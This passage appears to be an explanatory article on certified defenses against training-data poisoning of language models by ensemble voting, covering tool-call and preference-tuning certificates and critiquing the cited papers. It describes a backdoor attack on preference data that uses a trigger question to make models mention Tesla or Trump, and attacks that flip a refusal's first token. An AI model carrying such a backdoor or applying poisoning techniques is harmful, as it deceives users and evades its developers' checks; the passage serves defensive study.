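The attacker needs five votes to make "ten" win outright, so the guarantee covers four poisoned samples, or three if "ten" wins ties. The stability radius is zero because moving one vote from "two" to "three" changes the output.

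The paper's formula gives the target's final vote count, so the defender has to subtract the target's initial votes. The underlying calculation is older than the paper, since COPA's test of whether an attacker can force a particular action in reinforcement learning counts votes in the same way.

### Whole phrases and several prompts

With token-by-token voting, the models have to wait for one another after every token. With phrase-level voting, each model generates several tokens independently, and the whole phrase counts as one vote. The certificates work as before, with phrases in place of tokens. However, models rarely generate exactly the same words, so longer phrases split the votes more. Ghitu and Wicker found that certificates for five-token phrases were about as strong as those for single tokens early in a response and stronger later, partly because the models produced stock refusals.

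When the outputs are computer programs, the defender can count differently written programs as the same vote if they do the same thing. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (Si and Zhang, 2026) studies software that infers a program from a few input-output examples, as a spreadsheet does when it completes a column. The method splits the examples into groups, infers a program from each group, runs all the programs on the same inputs, and counts those with identical results as the same vote. This grouping cannot make up for having very few examples. On a public benchmark with three examples per task, the winner typically led by one vote, which gives a certified radius of zero, and an attacker who corrupted two of the three examples made the vote fail on all 79 tasks.

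In a conversation, the attacker may have to win more than one vote. If a user replies "Are you sure?" to a harmful answer, the attacker also has to win the vote on the next response. Ghitu and Wicker handle this by adapting the integer program for collective certificates to an attacker who wants the harmful target on as many prompts as possible. Corrupting a model then helps the attacker most if the model voted for one of the leading tokens, and not at all if it already voted for the target.

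The printed integer program has two errors. It lets the attacker exploit only the models that already vote for the target, and its theorem counts the attacked prompts as safe. The accompanying proof describes the correct rule, so the collective results hold only if the code implemented that rule.

### Certified budgets for tool calls and preference data

The largest certificates are for tool calls. The median radius of 249 for the 500-model ensemble described earlier is a validity radius, equal to about 0.5% of the training examples. The targeted and standard calculations give almost the same radius when the models are nearly unanimous, so the new algorithm contributes little to this result.

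Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. Ghitu and Wicker split Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses into 20 partitions and tuned a copy of a small language model on each. They used the dataset's helpful but unsafe responses as the harmful targets. The table shows the share of prompts for which the first token was certain not to change, and the share for which it was certain not to become the first token of the unsafe response.

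| Model | Poisoned pairs | Cannot change, plain vote | Cannot change, run-off | Cannot become the harmful token, plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 5 | 70.2% | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| OLMo-1B | 9 | 45.5% | 62.0% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 5 | 45.2% | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Gemma2-2B | 9 | 9.6% | 42.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5 | 67.4% | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 9 | 22.5% | 53.9% | 38.6% |

The first token matters because many attacks work by replacing a refusal such as "Sorry" with "Sure". The run-off helped far more here than on images, probably because votes scatter more widely over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. With nine poisoned pairs, the run-off prevented any change to the first token more often than the plain vote prevented the harmful change. The two tests used slightly different sampling settings, but a validity certificate for the run-off looks worth developing.

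The guarantees cover only the beginning of a response. With one poisoned pair, the plain vote kept about six tokens stable on average and the run-off about eight. With five poisoned pairs, the averages fell to between one and two tokens for the plain vote and between three and five for the run-off.

The validity horizon is meant to measure how far into the unsafe response the protection extends. It was 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned pair. But it is defined as the last position at which the attacker fails, so the attacker may still succeed at earlier positions.

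The collective certificate gave much higher figures for the first token. Against nine poisoned pairs, it guaranteed that the responses to between 92.6% and 99% of the prompts would not start with the harmful token. These figures come from batches of 100 separate prompts, not from conversations. Only the lower figures in the table apply against an attacker who targets a single prompt.

Ghitu and Wicker also list instruction following among the settings they certify, but report no separate experiment for it. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning, which they used for tool calls, is more secure than preference tuning. But the two experiments also differed in task, models and number of partitions, so they do not isolate the effect of the training method.

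### A measured attack on preference data

Ghitu and Wicker also ran an attack that manipulated about 10% of the preference data. They changed the preferred responses to mention a target such as Tesla or Trump, and used the question "What do you think?" as the trigger. Attack success is the increase, relative to a model trained on clean data, in how often responses mention the target when the prompt contains the trigger.

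With Trump as the target and a temperature of 0.25, which allows little randomness in word choice, attack success was 35.7% against a single OLMo-1B and 1.49% against an ensemble of 20 models. For the most successful attack on a single model, which had Tesla as the target at temperature 0.8, the ensemble reduced the success rate from 48.9% to 5.73%. Attack success was lower against the ensemble in all 24 comparisons, although some attacks rarely succeeded even against a single Gemma2-2B.

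The certificates don't explain these measured reductions, because an attack on 10% of the data reaches all 20 partitions, and a vote of 20 models can certify a prediction against at most ten changes. A stronger attack designed for the ensemble might succeed more often.

Voting may not be the only cause of the improvement either. The single model trained for 5,000 steps and each ensemble model for 250, which kept the total training the same. The ensemble models may have learned the backdoor less well because they trained for less time. Testing one of them alone would separate this effect from the effect of voting. Token-by-token voting may also remove a name that the poisoned models output at different points in their responses.

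### The cost of writing by vote

Every model in the ensemble has to process every token, so the 500-model tool-calling ensemble took about 500 times as long as one model on a single GPU. Checking validity takes additional time because the defender has to prompt all the models again at every token of each harmful phrase. Voting on five-token phrases reduces this extra work to about a fifth.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, avoid the extra computation by training a single model to imitate the ensemble. They split the data by source and fine-tune one model on each part. One of their rules for combining the models scores each possible next token by the lowest probability any model assigns to it. They use the combined models to write new training responses, then train a fresh model on those responses.

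In one test, two datasets both taught the models to end each response with a joke, and each also taught a different unwanted opening. The new model ended 301 of 320 responses with a joke, the ensemble ended 305 with one, and neither produced an unwanted opening. The ensemble, however, had to run several models for every token.

The new model has no certificate, because it learns from text that all the fine-tuned models helped to write. A stability certificate would carry over to it if the prompts were trustworthy, the certificate covered every token of every response in its training data, and training were repeatable. An attack within the budget would then leave both the data and the resulting model unchanged. Certificates that cover only the first few tokens of a response are far too short to meet the second condition.
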